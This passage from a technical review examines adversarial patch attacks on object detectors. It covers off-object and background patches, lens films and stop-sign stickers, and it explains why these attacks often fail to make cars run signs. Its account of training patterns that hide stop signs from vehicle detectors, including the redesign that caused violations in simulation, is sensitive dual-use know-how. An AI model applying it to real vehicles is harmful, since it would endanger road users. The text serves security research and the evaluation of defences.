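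The required size is a serious practical limit. A patch 100 pixels wide takes up 24% of the width of a 416-pixel image. If the camera has a horizontal field of view of 60°, the patch's real width must be

0.24 × 2 × distance × tan 30° ≈ 0.28 × distance

A patch 5 m away must be 1.4 m wide, and one 20 m away must be about 5.5 m wide, the size of a billboard. An ordinary roadside sign would fill enough of the image only when the car was very close to it.

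### Printed patches

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam while YOLOv3 processed the video in real time. The patch suppressed detections under natural light, even of moving objects, as long as it stayed still. Its influence weakened with distance. When the patch was at the side of the scene, they had to enlarge it to hide distant objects, and it still failed against objects that the detector found with high confidence. The test shows that the attack can work in print, but they published only example frames and a video, with no success rate.

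The first patches that Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed didn't push any object below the confidence threshold of 0.5, so no detections disappeared. They had varied only the patch's position during training. After they added random changes of colour, brightness, contrast and size, and rotations of up to 15° each way, they report success rates of 56.1% for random placement and 35.8% for the growing window.

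The paper lists these two rates under real-world experiments but describes them as averages of five runs on 10,000 COCO images, so they seem to measure how well the more robust patches work when pasted into photographs. If so, the drop from 73.5% to 56.1% comes from training for more varied conditions, and the success rate of the printed patches is unknown.

*Breaking the Illusion*, from Graz University of Technology, is the most systematic test of printed patches. It used a fixed indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The researchers used Lee and Kolter's method to make a "global" patch against YOLOv3, meant to suppress every detection in the scene. They also made a "local" patch against YOLOv5, which had to overlap its target. They varied one condition at a time and repeated the changes digitally.

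The global patch usually took up 25% of the image's width. It lost its effect on the tennis racket at a distance of 400 pixels, which is only about 1.25 times the patch's width if the frames were 1,280 pixels wide, as the main camera's 720p format implies. A patch with such a short range hides only nearby objects.

The printed patch still worked when tilted up to 40° away from the camera, but not when rotated more than 20° in the plane of the image. Dim light made little difference. In bright light, with the camera's exposure fixed, parts of the image became overexposed and mAP returned to the level measured without a patch. A camera with automatic exposure might preserve the pattern.

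The printed patch failed under coloured light with hues from blue to magenta, but changing the hue digitally weakened it only slightly and over a different range of hues. In one example, mAP was 0.40 with the printed patch under coloured light and 0.14 in the digital version. The researchers trained a small neural network to match the real colours more closely, but it couldn't fully reproduce the effect. Random hue changes during training may therefore be a poor substitute for real coloured light.

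The tennis racket was hard to hide and often needed a larger or closer patch. The researchers attribute this to the training data, because COCO has about 5,000 tennis rackets and over 250,000 people. This is plausible, since common classes contribute more to a loss computed over all the real objects. But under Lee and Kolter's clipped patch, people kept the highest AP of any class (23.1 at a threshold of 0.5), so being common in the training data doesn't make a class easy to suppress.

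*Breaking the Illusion* reports detailed results only for the global patch. For the local patch, it gives only the smallest sizes that clearly reduced confidence: 11 cm square for the tennis racket and 7 cm square for the other objects. These sizes suggest that hiding one object by overlapping it needs a much smaller patch than suppressing a whole scene. But the two patches attacked different YOLO versions, so the study can't show how much of the difference comes from position.

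### Attacks on attention

In a transformer-based detector, a patch that isn't on an object can also affect distant objects through the attention layers, which compare every position in the image with every other and mix in information from the positions that match best. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) trained patches to draw that attention to themselves. It placed the patch near the top left corner and set the target class to "background", so a successful attack makes the detector miss objects instead of relabelling them.

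On 100 COCO images, the attack cut the mAP of one version of DETR to 2.07. It usually worked considerably better than training the patch on DETR's classification loss alone. The attacks in the *DisPatch* tests weren't designed to exploit attention, so DETR's better results there are weak evidence that transformers resist patches.

### Other shapes and whole backgrounds

Most off-object patches are square or rectangular. In *Universal Shape of Strong Remote Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Oonishi and Nakai (2025) looked for better shapes that work across many images. In networks built mainly from small filters that move one pixel at a time, a patch's effect spreads from each pixel in roughly circular patterns. The best shape depends on the network, and in a test that imitated driving it was a crescent. A crescent could keep more of the patch close to an object without covering it.

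Other researchers have replaced the whole background. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) describes an early version, which made faint changes to background patches and lowered mAP by about 42% on both one-stage and two-stage detectors. Some of that loss came with false boxes. In one photograph, the detector missed a bottle and reported a "person" in the background.

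Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, went further and trained one pattern to replace everything except the objects:

altered image = image × object mask + pattern × background mask

The object mask is 1 on the objects and 0 elsewhere, and the background mask is the reverse. Minimizing the loss lowers the objectness and size of every reported box. The experiments cover 19 detectors on COCO and include a random-noise background as a control. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for three of the detectors.

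| Detector | Original image | Noise | Pattern trained on YOLOv5x | Pattern trained on this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 68.9 | 59.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 66.1 | 57.4 | 54.7 | 36.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 59.4 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 38.5 |

The pattern worked well against the YOLOv5x model used to train it, but on the other two detectors it did less than three points more damage than noise. A later version, *Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack* (2027), says the method "generalizes well across diverse objects and models", but these figures don't support that claim for patterns trained on YOLOv5x. Patterns trained on Cascade R-CNN, a detector with several classification stages, transferred better and lowered YOLOv5x's mAP to 50.8.

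The detector still detected some objects even when the attacker controlled the whole background. Lian and colleagues found that these were mostly objects surrounded by other objects, such as a phone in front of people. The pattern can't replace the pixels around such an object because the mask also protects the surrounding objects.

They also filmed a cola bottle in front of an LED screen. Faster R-CNN found the bottle in 100% of frames against a clean background, 43% against noise and 14% against a pattern trained on that detector, so noise accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. YOLOv5m found the bottle in 93% of frames with noise and in none with a pattern trained on it, which is much stronger evidence that the training matters. Faster R-CNN found the bottle in 91% of frames with a pattern trained on YOLOv5n, more than twice as often as with noise.

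*Adversarial Background*, by Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, used a similar full-scene texture to hide people. The texture lowered YOLOv5s's recall by 43 percentage points in simulation and prevented detection in 70% of video frames when shown on a 70-inch monitor. An attacker could build such a backdrop in a controlled space, such as an entrance hall, but could hardly cover the background of a street.

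An arbitrary adversarial patch does not suppress every detection in the scene. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches that had not been trained against detectors, and they lowered mAP on COCO only from 36.9 to 33.6 for Faster R-CNN and from 36.7 to 33.4 for YOLOv8. Adding noise to the images did more damage, cutting these scores to 20.9 and 15.9.

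## Hiding one class from a distance through scene context

A patch in the corner of a picture can lower a detector's score for a car on the other side, because the detector also uses pixels outside a box to score it. Saha and colleagues used this dependence to hide one chosen class of object. They then retrained the detector to rely less on an object's surroundings, which gives the best evidence of why such patches work.

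### The receptive field

The receptive field of an output neuron is the area of the image that can influence it. A first-layer filter of 3 by 3 pixels gives a receptive field 3 pixels wide, and each later layer widens it:

new width = old width + (filter width − 1) × step

The step is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions on the layer's input. It doubles each time the network halves the feature map, so a 3-by-3 filter adds 2 pixels to the width at the start of YOLOv2 but 64 near the end. The final width is 566 pixels, more than the 416-pixel images that Saha and colleagues used. A neuron in the middle of the output grid can therefore respond to any pixel in the image.

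The detector learns to use this wide view during training because aeroplanes tend to appear against sky or runways, and these surroundings help it recognise one that is small or blurred. In tests by Lian and colleagues, even replacing the background with random noise lowered YOLOv5x's mAP by almost 10 points.

The original R-CNN, an ancestor of Faster R-CNN, ran its network separately on each proposed region, so a patch outside a region could not affect that region's scores. YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN process the whole image once and share the features among all boxes. They are faster and more accurate than R-CNN, but a distant patch can change the features they use for an object.

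Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the output more than pixels near its edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that this influence follows a bell curve, so most of it comes from a fraction of the theoretical area. If the curve has a standard deviation of 80 pixels, a pixel 80 pixels from the centre has 61% of the central pixel's influence. This falls to 14% at 160 pixels and 1% at 240 pixels.

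Attacks on detectors weaken with distance in the same way. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* tested faint background patches at increasing distances from the objects, using losses aimed only at correct detections. The patches did steadily less damage to five versions of Faster R-CNN as the gap grew. In one photograph, a person the detector had missed was detected again when the gap widened from 0.2 to 0.6 of the object's longest side.

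The same study found that detection of small objects was easier to disrupt. On Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, the full attack cut mAP from 20.1 to 2.7 for the smallest of four size groups, but only from 70.4 to 64.3 for the largest. The researchers suggest this is because a fixed filter takes in more background around a small object. With the deeper ResNet-152, mAP for the largest objects fell further, from 72.0 to 43.2. Deeper networks have wider receptive fields, which may explain the difference, though the backbones differ in other ways too.

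### A corner patch for one class

Saha and colleagues placed a 100-by-100-pixel patch near the top left corner of each Pascal VOC photograph, where it covered just under 6% of the image. They started from a black square and trained it to lower YOLOv2's conditional class score for one class, such as "train", at the grid cells where the trains were. They left the objectness score alone because they wanted to remove correct detections, not create false ones.

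Some patches were trained for a single image and others to hide a class in any image. These universal patches were trained on half of the images and tested on the other half. The mAP figures include corrections for occlusion and for false boxes on the patch.

| Patch | mAP without patch | mAP with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for each image | 76.04 | 55.42 |
| Universal, one per class | 76.85 | 56.24 |

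The universal patches affected some classes far more than others. AP fell from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes and from 87.59 to 42.07 for trains, but only from 75.41 to 65.20 for people. AP for dining tables fell by less than half a point. The average drop of about 20 points is therefore a poor guide to how well an attacker could hide pedestrians.

Smaller universal patches were much less effective, lowering mAP by only 0.4 points at 50 by 50 pixels and 4.6 at 75 by 75, compared with 20.6 for the full-size patch. An attacker's printed sign would therefore have to fill a large part of the camera's view, as would a patch meant to suppress the whole scene.

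Saha and colleagues also trained universal patches on KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car. AP fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians. These driving scenes are closer to the attack that worries them, in which someone puts a patch on a wall or roadside billboard, but they pasted the patches in digitally rather than printing them.

Some of the lost detections may be wrong labels rather than missing boxes, since lowering only the class score in YOLOv2 often just changes the label, and either error lowers AP. In a separate test, Saha and colleagues trained patches for individual images to push objectness below their detection threshold of 0.005, which would remove the box itself. That attack lowered mAP from 76.04 to 58.49, so a distant patch can also reduce objectness.

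The main attack is meant to hide one class and leave the others visible, unlike the objectness attack, which does not depend on class. Saha and colleagues say the main attack does this, but their tables report AP only for the attacked class. Without AP for the other classes, it is hard to tell how selective the patches are.

### Why mAP did not fall to zero

DPatch brought mAP close to zero, but its pixel values were unclipped, whereas Saha and colleagues clipped theirs. Lee and Kolter also clipped their patch, which makes it the fairer comparison. Their patch removed 75% of YOLOv3's mAP at their lowest confidence threshold, while Saha and colleagues' universal corner patches removed 27% of YOLOv2's.

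Several differences in method could explain the remaining gap. Saha and colleagues attacked a single score, while Lee and Kolter attacked the whole training loss. Lee and Kolter also did not correct their mAP for occlusion or false boxes. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) attributes the success of earlier off-object attacks to false boxes, but these can explain only part of the drop.

The corner patches may also have been undertrained. A patch trained for one image should do at least as well as a universal patch, because it has to work on only one image. Yet both kinds lowered mAP by 20.6 points. Each single-image patch got at most 250 training steps, whereas the universal patches got 100 passes through the training images with ten steps on each. Longer training on single images might have lowered mAP further, so 55.42 should not be taken as the lowest mAP a corner patch can reach.

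### Training a detector to ignore the surroundings

If the patch works through context, a detector that uses less context should resist it. Saha and colleagues tried two ways of retraining YOLOv2 to use less context.

The first penalises the detector when a box's score depends on features outside the box. At each position (i, j) of an intermediate layer, they add up the gradients of the score y over all channels k, ignoring their signs:

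β(i,j) = sum over k of |∂y/∂A_k(i,j)|

where A_k is the activation of channel k. They then compute the share of the total that lies inside the box:

share inside = (sum of β inside the box) / (sum of β over the whole map)

If β adds up to 10 over the map and 6 of that lies inside the box, the share is 0.6. Training rewards a higher share alongside the usual detection loss, so the detector learns to base each score on the object itself.

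The second remedy changes the training photographs. Saha and colleagues cut a labelled object out of one picture and pasted it at the same position in another, blurring its edges so that they would not reveal the pasting. An aeroplane might appear in a living room. Because the surroundings no longer predict the object, using them helps the detector less.

They also built a version of YOLOv2 with 1×1 filters in all the later layers, which cuts the receptive field from 566 pixels to about 180. The table gives each detector's mAP under universal patches trained against it.

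| Detector | Without patch | With patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Pasted objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| 1-by-1 filters | 59.55 | 59.57 | none |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the attack depends on the receptive field. With 1-by-1 filters, the patch lies outside the receptive field of most output neurons, and the attack has no effect. But these filters also lower the score on clean images by 17 points, so the detector without a patch is barely better than ordinary YOLOv2 with one. Large objects become especially hard to detect because they no longer fit inside the smaller receptive field.

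The gradient penalty is the best compromise. It lowers mAP on clean images by less than one point and removes nearly half of the patch's effect. Training on pasted objects removes about three-quarters of the effect but lowers mAP on clean images by 11 points, and the detector's mAP under attack is still lower than with the gradient penalty.

The penalty may leave so much of the effect partly because it acts on an intermediate layer, where each position already has a receptive field of 166 pixels. A position just inside the box can therefore depend on pixels up to 83 pixels outside it. Another possible reason is that a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a patch is a large change.

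Adversarial training, in which the detector trains on attacked images, did worse. With patches made in 30 steps each, mAP was 70.47 on clean images and 50.47 under attack, both lower than for ordinary YOLOv2. Using 2,000 steps per patch took almost six days and lowered both figures further.

Two simpler defences failed once the attacker trained against them. Blurring the image raised mAP under attack from 56.24 to 71.53, but patches trained with the blur lowered it to 53.25. A separate network recognised the patch in 98% of attacked images. After Saha and colleagues added a term for fooling this network to the training loss, the network recognised the patch in only 6% of them, while the detector's mAP stayed low at 57.66.

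Context can also help a defender. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a system to learn which objects and backgrounds normally occur together, and to flag a region whose label does not fit. For example, a sign labelled as a speed limit beside a pedestrian crossing may be a stop sign with an adversarial sticker. In most tests, the system had an over 95% chance of rating an attacked region as more suspicious than a normal one. But the attacks changed the object or region being judged, so the results don't show whether the system would notice a patch elsewhere in the scene. Such a defence also needs the contextual information that the gradient penalty is meant to remove.

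### Distance in transformer detectors

In a transformer-based detector such as DETR, a distant patch does not have to work through a receptive field that weakens with distance. DETR first computes a feature map with a convolutional network, then treats each position on the map as a token. For each token, the attention layers turn the match scores s of all the tokens into weights:

weight(i) = e^(s_i) / sum over j of e^(s_j)

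If 625 tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.16%. If a patch raises one token's score from 0 to 10 while the rest stay at 0, that token's weight rises to 97%. The formula doesn't depend on distance, so a token in the corner can dominate the features of an object anywhere in the picture.

The corner patches in *Give Me Your Attention* produced this effect through a single token. They measured 64 by 64 pixels and covered less than 0.64% of the image, about a ninth of the share that Saha and colleagues used. The attack reduced DETR's mAP to 2.07 with a ResNet-101 backbone but was weaker with ResNet-50, where mAP fell from 53.00 to 21.03. The evaluation excluded boxes that lay mostly on the patch, so false detections there don't explain the drop.

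DETR therefore looks much more vulnerable to a distant patch than YOLOv2, but the two attacks also differed in other ways. The DETR attack targeted all classes at once and ran for 1,000 steps. *Give Me Your Attention* compared architectures more directly, in image classification, using a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the corner of the image. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 49.0% on a convolutional ResNet-50 and from 85.0% to 0.1% on a ViT-B transformer. The researchers add that a patch in the centre might have lowered the convolutional network's accuracy more.

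In Deformable DETR, a later transformer, each token attends to only a few points, for example four, and the model learns where to place them. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, found that an attack designed for ordinary attention had little effect on this detector, because no single token is certain to receive attention from all the others. They then trained patches to move the attention points. In one version, one patch directs the points towards a second patch, whose pattern disrupts detection.

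These patches lowered AP to 0% while covering less than 0.4% of the image. But Alam and colleagues spread them over the image without keeping them off the objects, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of context. They also set no limit on how far a patch could change the pixels, so the patches may share DPatch's unfair advantage. The attack in *Corrupting Attention* (2026) targets both kinds of attention and removed over 93% of DETR's mAP, but it alters the whole image.

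*Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) compared three families of detector on images with adversarial stickers of random size at random positions. Faster R-CNN had the lowest mAP, followed by DETR and then YOLOv5. Some stickers could cover objects, so this ranking doesn't separate occlusion from effects at a distance. A fair test would train a patch for each detector, keep it off every object, and measure missed objects at several distances.

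### A sticker on the camera lens

An attacker who can reach the camera can put a patch on the lens instead of in the scene. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) printed coloured ovals on a transparent film of about 15 by 8 mm and stuck it to the lens. The film was meant to hide every stop sign from YOLOv5 while leaving people, cars and other objects detectable.

A sticker this close to the lens is out of focus, so fine patterns are useless. Zolfi and colleagues instead adjusted the position, size, shape and colour of a few blurry ovals. They simulated the film by mixing its colour with the scene:

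new pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × film colour

where α is the film's opacity. With an opacity of 0.4, a pixel of brightness 0.8 behind a film colour of 0.2 becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

Their loss combines four terms:

L = 0.74 × stop-sign confidence + 0.15 × IoU + 0.10 × change in other classes + 0.01 × NPS

The third term is the average change the film causes in the confidence of other classes. It discourages the easy solution of blocking the camera. The NPS is the usual penalty on colours that a printer can't reproduce.

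For the physical test, they pointed a webcam at a computer screen playing driving videos. The table gives the share of objects that YOLOv5 no longer detected at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

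The film hid 42.27% of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of other objects. Random ovals hid about half as many signs, so training accounts for roughly 22 percentage points of the effect. Training added only 2 points to the losses in other classes, which is good evidence that the trained film is selective. In most scenes, the detector eventually found the sign, but so late that a car would have had little time to respond.

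Unlike a patch in the scene, the film stays at the same place in every frame and does not shrink as the car moves away from an object. It also tints the pixels of any sign that passes behind one of its ovals, so its success does not show that context alone can hide a sign. The attacker needs access to the camera, for example before the manufacturer installs it, but one film then affects every stop sign the car encounters.

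Making the film stronger also makes it less selective and easier to notice. In digital tests, increasing the number of ovals from 3 to 15 lowered AP for stop signs from 91.15 to 47.9, but it also lowered AP for other classes from 95.44 to 72.49. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) describes a similar trade-off for a later attack of the same kind, in which a more transparent film is harder to notice but less reliable.

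The film trained on YOLOv5 also lowered stop-sign AP from 94.31 to 54.53 on Faster R-CNN and from 81.54 to 57.36 on YOLOv2. Zolfi and colleagues give no results for random ovals on these two detectors, so part of the drop may come from tinting alone. They also put plain coloured film on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. Red film stopped the car from detecting a stop sign, and cyan film made it display a red traffic light as green. Neither film carried a trained pattern, so the Tesla test doesn't show that the adversarial ovals work on a real car.

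## Printed tests on stop signs

Many of the early printed attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, since a car that misses one could cause a crash.

### The 2017 dispute

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that adversarial examples would rarely matter to a self-driving car, because its camera views a sign from many distances and angles. They cropped 100 stop signs from their own photographs, added noise to make YOLO detect nothing, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them again. At 0.5 m, the most effective noise cut YOLO's detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 m, YOLO detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the ordinary ones.

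The attack had no visible effect at 1.5 m, but an effect would have been hard to measure because YOLO missed most ordinary signs at that distance too. Greater distance didn't always weaken an attack. In a test of only 30 signs, using coarser noise made to fool a separate classifier, YOLO found 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 m but only 7% at 1.5 m, compared with 67% and 30% of ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works best at one distance and less well at others. However, they had not trained any pattern over a range of sizes, as EOT does, so they could not tell whether such a pattern would keep working as the distance changed.

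Evtimov, Eykholt and others showed that posters and stickers could make a road-sign classifier misread stop signs. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that group's photographs and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

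Lu and colleagues thought cropping explained why the printed patterns fooled a classifier but not detectors. Evtimov's group had cut the sign out of each frame and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector has to find its own box around the sign, and because its boxes are never exact, the pattern keeps shifting within them. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a printed pattern, not that detectors were immune.

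By December 2017, both groups had tested their attacks on real stop signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, put stickers on a sign, and in their video YOLOv2 detected it only when the camera was close. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, trained three patterns to lower Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score across many video frames. They stuck full-size prints on a real sign and drove past it, with an ordinary sign nearby as a control. The table gives the frames in which Faster R-CNN detected each sign.

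| Pattern | Altered sign | Ordinary sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1, large changes | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2, large changes | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3, extreme changes | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns hid the sign in at least 90% of frames when pasted in digitally, but only the third had a clear effect in print, and that effect depended on the background. Against trees, Faster R-CNN found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the ordinary one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 49% of frames and the ordinary one in 63%. Lu and colleagues suspected that poor contrast with the trees had helped hide the altered sign. In some of their digital successes, the detector mislabeled the sign as a kite.

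### Posters and stickers on a real sign

In their full 2018 study, Eykholt and colleagues tested two designs, a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers for its top and bottom. They optimized each to lower YOLOv2's highest stop-sign score. Each test video began 30 feet (9 m) from the sign and ended when the sign left the camera's view. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

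| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, laboratory | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, laboratory | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

At least at short range, these results contradict the claim that a moving camera protects a detector, but they also support part of the reasoning behind it. In early experiments, the patterns by Eykholt and colleagues failed when the sign moved from its original position in the image. They became robust to movement only after training with random positions and rotations.

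The rates don't show how often the detector missed the sign completely, because a frame counts as a success if it has no "stop sign" box, even if the detector labels the sign as something else. According to the group's 2017 note, the stickers caused the detector both to miss the sign and to mislabel it, as ShapeShifter's patterns did.

Eykholt and colleagues also give no miss rate for an ordinary sign. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, because it discarded boxes with a confidence below 80%, compared with 10% for YOLOv2. In the drive-by videos by Lu and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed the ordinary sign in 26% to 52% of frames. The 18.9% miss rate for stickers outdoors may therefore include many frames in which it would have missed the sign without them.

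The stickers often stopped working when part of the sign moved out of view, but the poster did not. Poor light, long distances and sharp angles also weakened the attacks, because the camera lost the pattern's details while the sign's shape, colour and lettering remained clear.

### Tests out to 25 metres

Zhao and colleagues tested distances up to 25 m and angles up to 60°. Their hiding attack used stickers covering 20% to 25% of a real stop sign. Their appearing attack used a 60 cm square poster that made the detector report a stop sign where there was none. The table gives the results for hiding the sign from YOLOv3 outdoors, along with the detector's misses on an ordinary sign.

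| View | Hidden by stickers | Ordinary sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 m, average over angles | 89% | 15% |
| 10–15 m, average over angles | 70% | 0.5% |
| 60°, average over 5–25 m | 83% | 9% |
| Straight on, average over 5–25 m | 60% | 2% |

The stickers worked best from far away and from the side. YOLOv3 also missed ordinary signs more often in those views, but that explains only part of the difference. At 20–25 m, YOLOv3 would have missed the sign in 15% of frames even without the stickers. The stickers hid it in about 87% of the remaining frames, compared with 70% at 10–15 m.

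On a cloudy day, the appearing attack succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5–10 m, whatever the angle, but its success rate fell with distance. The attack works only if the camera captures the fake sign's details, while a real sign is easier to hide when the camera captures less detail.

Zhao and colleagues report their highest success rate, 92.4%, for hiding a stop sign from YOLOv3 indoors. Outdoors, the rate was 53% with the sign on a pole and 76.6% without the pole, so YOLOv3 probably uses the pole as evidence for the sign. The setting mattered less for Faster R-CNN, where the attack succeeded 75.1% of the time indoors and 67% outdoors with the sign on a pole. A laboratory test of a sign without a pole may therefore make an attack look stronger than it would be on a street.

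Stickers made for Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from YOLOv3 in 76.8% of outdoor frames. Those made for YOLOv3 hid it from Faster R-CNN in only 21% of frames, even indoors. Wu and colleagues found the reverse with patches meant to hide people, where the patch trained on YOLOv2 transferred better.

Some of these successes could also be cases where the detector mislabelled the sign instead of missing it. Zhao and colleagues count every frame in which the attack fools the detector as a success, and designed one style of sticker to contain a pattern that YOLOv3 recognises as a clock.

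They also filmed from a moving car, starting 25 m from the sign. At 30 km/h, the stickers fooled the detector in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads, almost the same as at 6 km/h. However, they filmed with a phone and did not test how a driving system would respond.

### What a missed frame means for a car

A self-driving car normally uses several frames to decide whether to stop. A tracker links the detector's boxes over time and predicts where an object should be when the detector misses it. The tracker starts following an object after H detections in a row and drops it after R misses in a row. In Baidu's Apollo driving software, H is 4 and R is 6.

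With these settings, an attack that hides a sign from the detector in 83% of frames can still fail. If the tracker is already following the sign and the detector finds it in every sixth frame, the tracker keeps it because there are never six misses in a row. But hiding the sign in every other frame from the start is enough to prevent tracking, because the tracker needs four detections in a row to start following it.

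The distance at which the misses occur matters too. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so to make it run the sign, the attacker has to keep the tracker from following the sign until the car is closer than that.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether earlier attacks could make a self-driving car run a stop sign. They printed stop signs from three earlier studies, including those by Eykholt and Zhao, and filmed them at the roadside from 45 m down to 4 m. They then fed the detection rates for each distance into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a braking controller. None of the attacks made the simulated car run the stop sign in ten trials at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph).

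The attacks had looked much more dangerous when judged by their frame-by-frame success rates, which reached 71.2% for the attack by Eykholt and colleagues on YOLOv2. Most of that figure comes from the detector's short range. YOLOv2 never found even an ordinary sign beyond 20 m, so its average miss rate for ordinary signs over the nine distance ranges was already about 66%, and the pattern added only about 5 percentage points. The stickers by Zhao and colleagues had little effect at 15–20 m, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, where YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames.

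The zero-violation result depends on the car's settings. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36 m to stop, compared with about 20 m at 6 m/s². With the gentler braking, an earlier attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the stop sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. The simulator also dropped detections at random, frame by frame. Real misses probably come in longer streaks, because consecutive frames have similar light and viewing angles, and longer streaks are more likely to make a tracker drop the sign.

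Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. They excluded very close views from training and changed how often each sign size appeared. A sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. For a car moving at constant speed, this gives

probability of size s ∝ 1/s²

If a sign is 50 pixels wide at 20 m, it is 100 pixels wide at 10 m and 200 at 5 m. The car takes twice as long to drive from 20 m to 10 m as from 10 m to 5 m, but the sign's width in pixels grows half as much over the first stretch. Earlier attacks sampled sizes uniformly, so they gave too much weight to close views. The table shows the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign.

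| Detector and speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues excluded speeds at which the car sometimes ran an ordinary stop sign, so their results show that printed patterns can cause violations in simulation. However, the attacker had the detector's weights and chose training distances to suit the car's braking. The attack worked less well on slow cars because they can brake later, when the sign is large in the image.

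*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a printed ShapeShifter sign with a real vehicle. The sign fooled the vehicle's detector at 25 m and 20 m, but a second model on the vehicle, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it at both distances. An attack on the detector alone may therefore fail if the car also uses other models.

### Production cars

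Carmakers do not publish their detectors' weights, so attacks on production cars are normally black-box. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system, but they were designed to be misread rather than missed.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested hiding attacks on four recent cars from popular brands. They recreated three published attacks, including those by Eykholt and Zhao, and trained each on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN. This gave six patterns for stop signs and six for 25 mph signs. They drove each car past each printed sign three times on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

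| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid it | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern worked, and both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. They used Eykholt and colleagues' attack trained on Faster R-CNN and Zhao and colleagues' attack trained on YOLOv5. The third attack had fooled a production car in its original study but failed on all four cars here. The original studies had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models.

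The last column of the table refers to a form of memory that Wang and colleagues found in the cars. They placed a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

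This memory makes hiding attacks harder, because a single second in which the car detects the sign can defeat them. It makes appearing attacks easier, because a fake sign may also need only one second of detection. Suppose a sign is in view for five seconds, the car needs one second of detection to store it, and a hiding attack has an independent 80% chance of success in each second. The chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A fake sign in view for the same time, with only a 20% chance of success per second, has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of being stored at least once.

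Wang and colleagues generalised this calculation for hiding attacks to

success = product over i of f_i^(d / (n × v × t))

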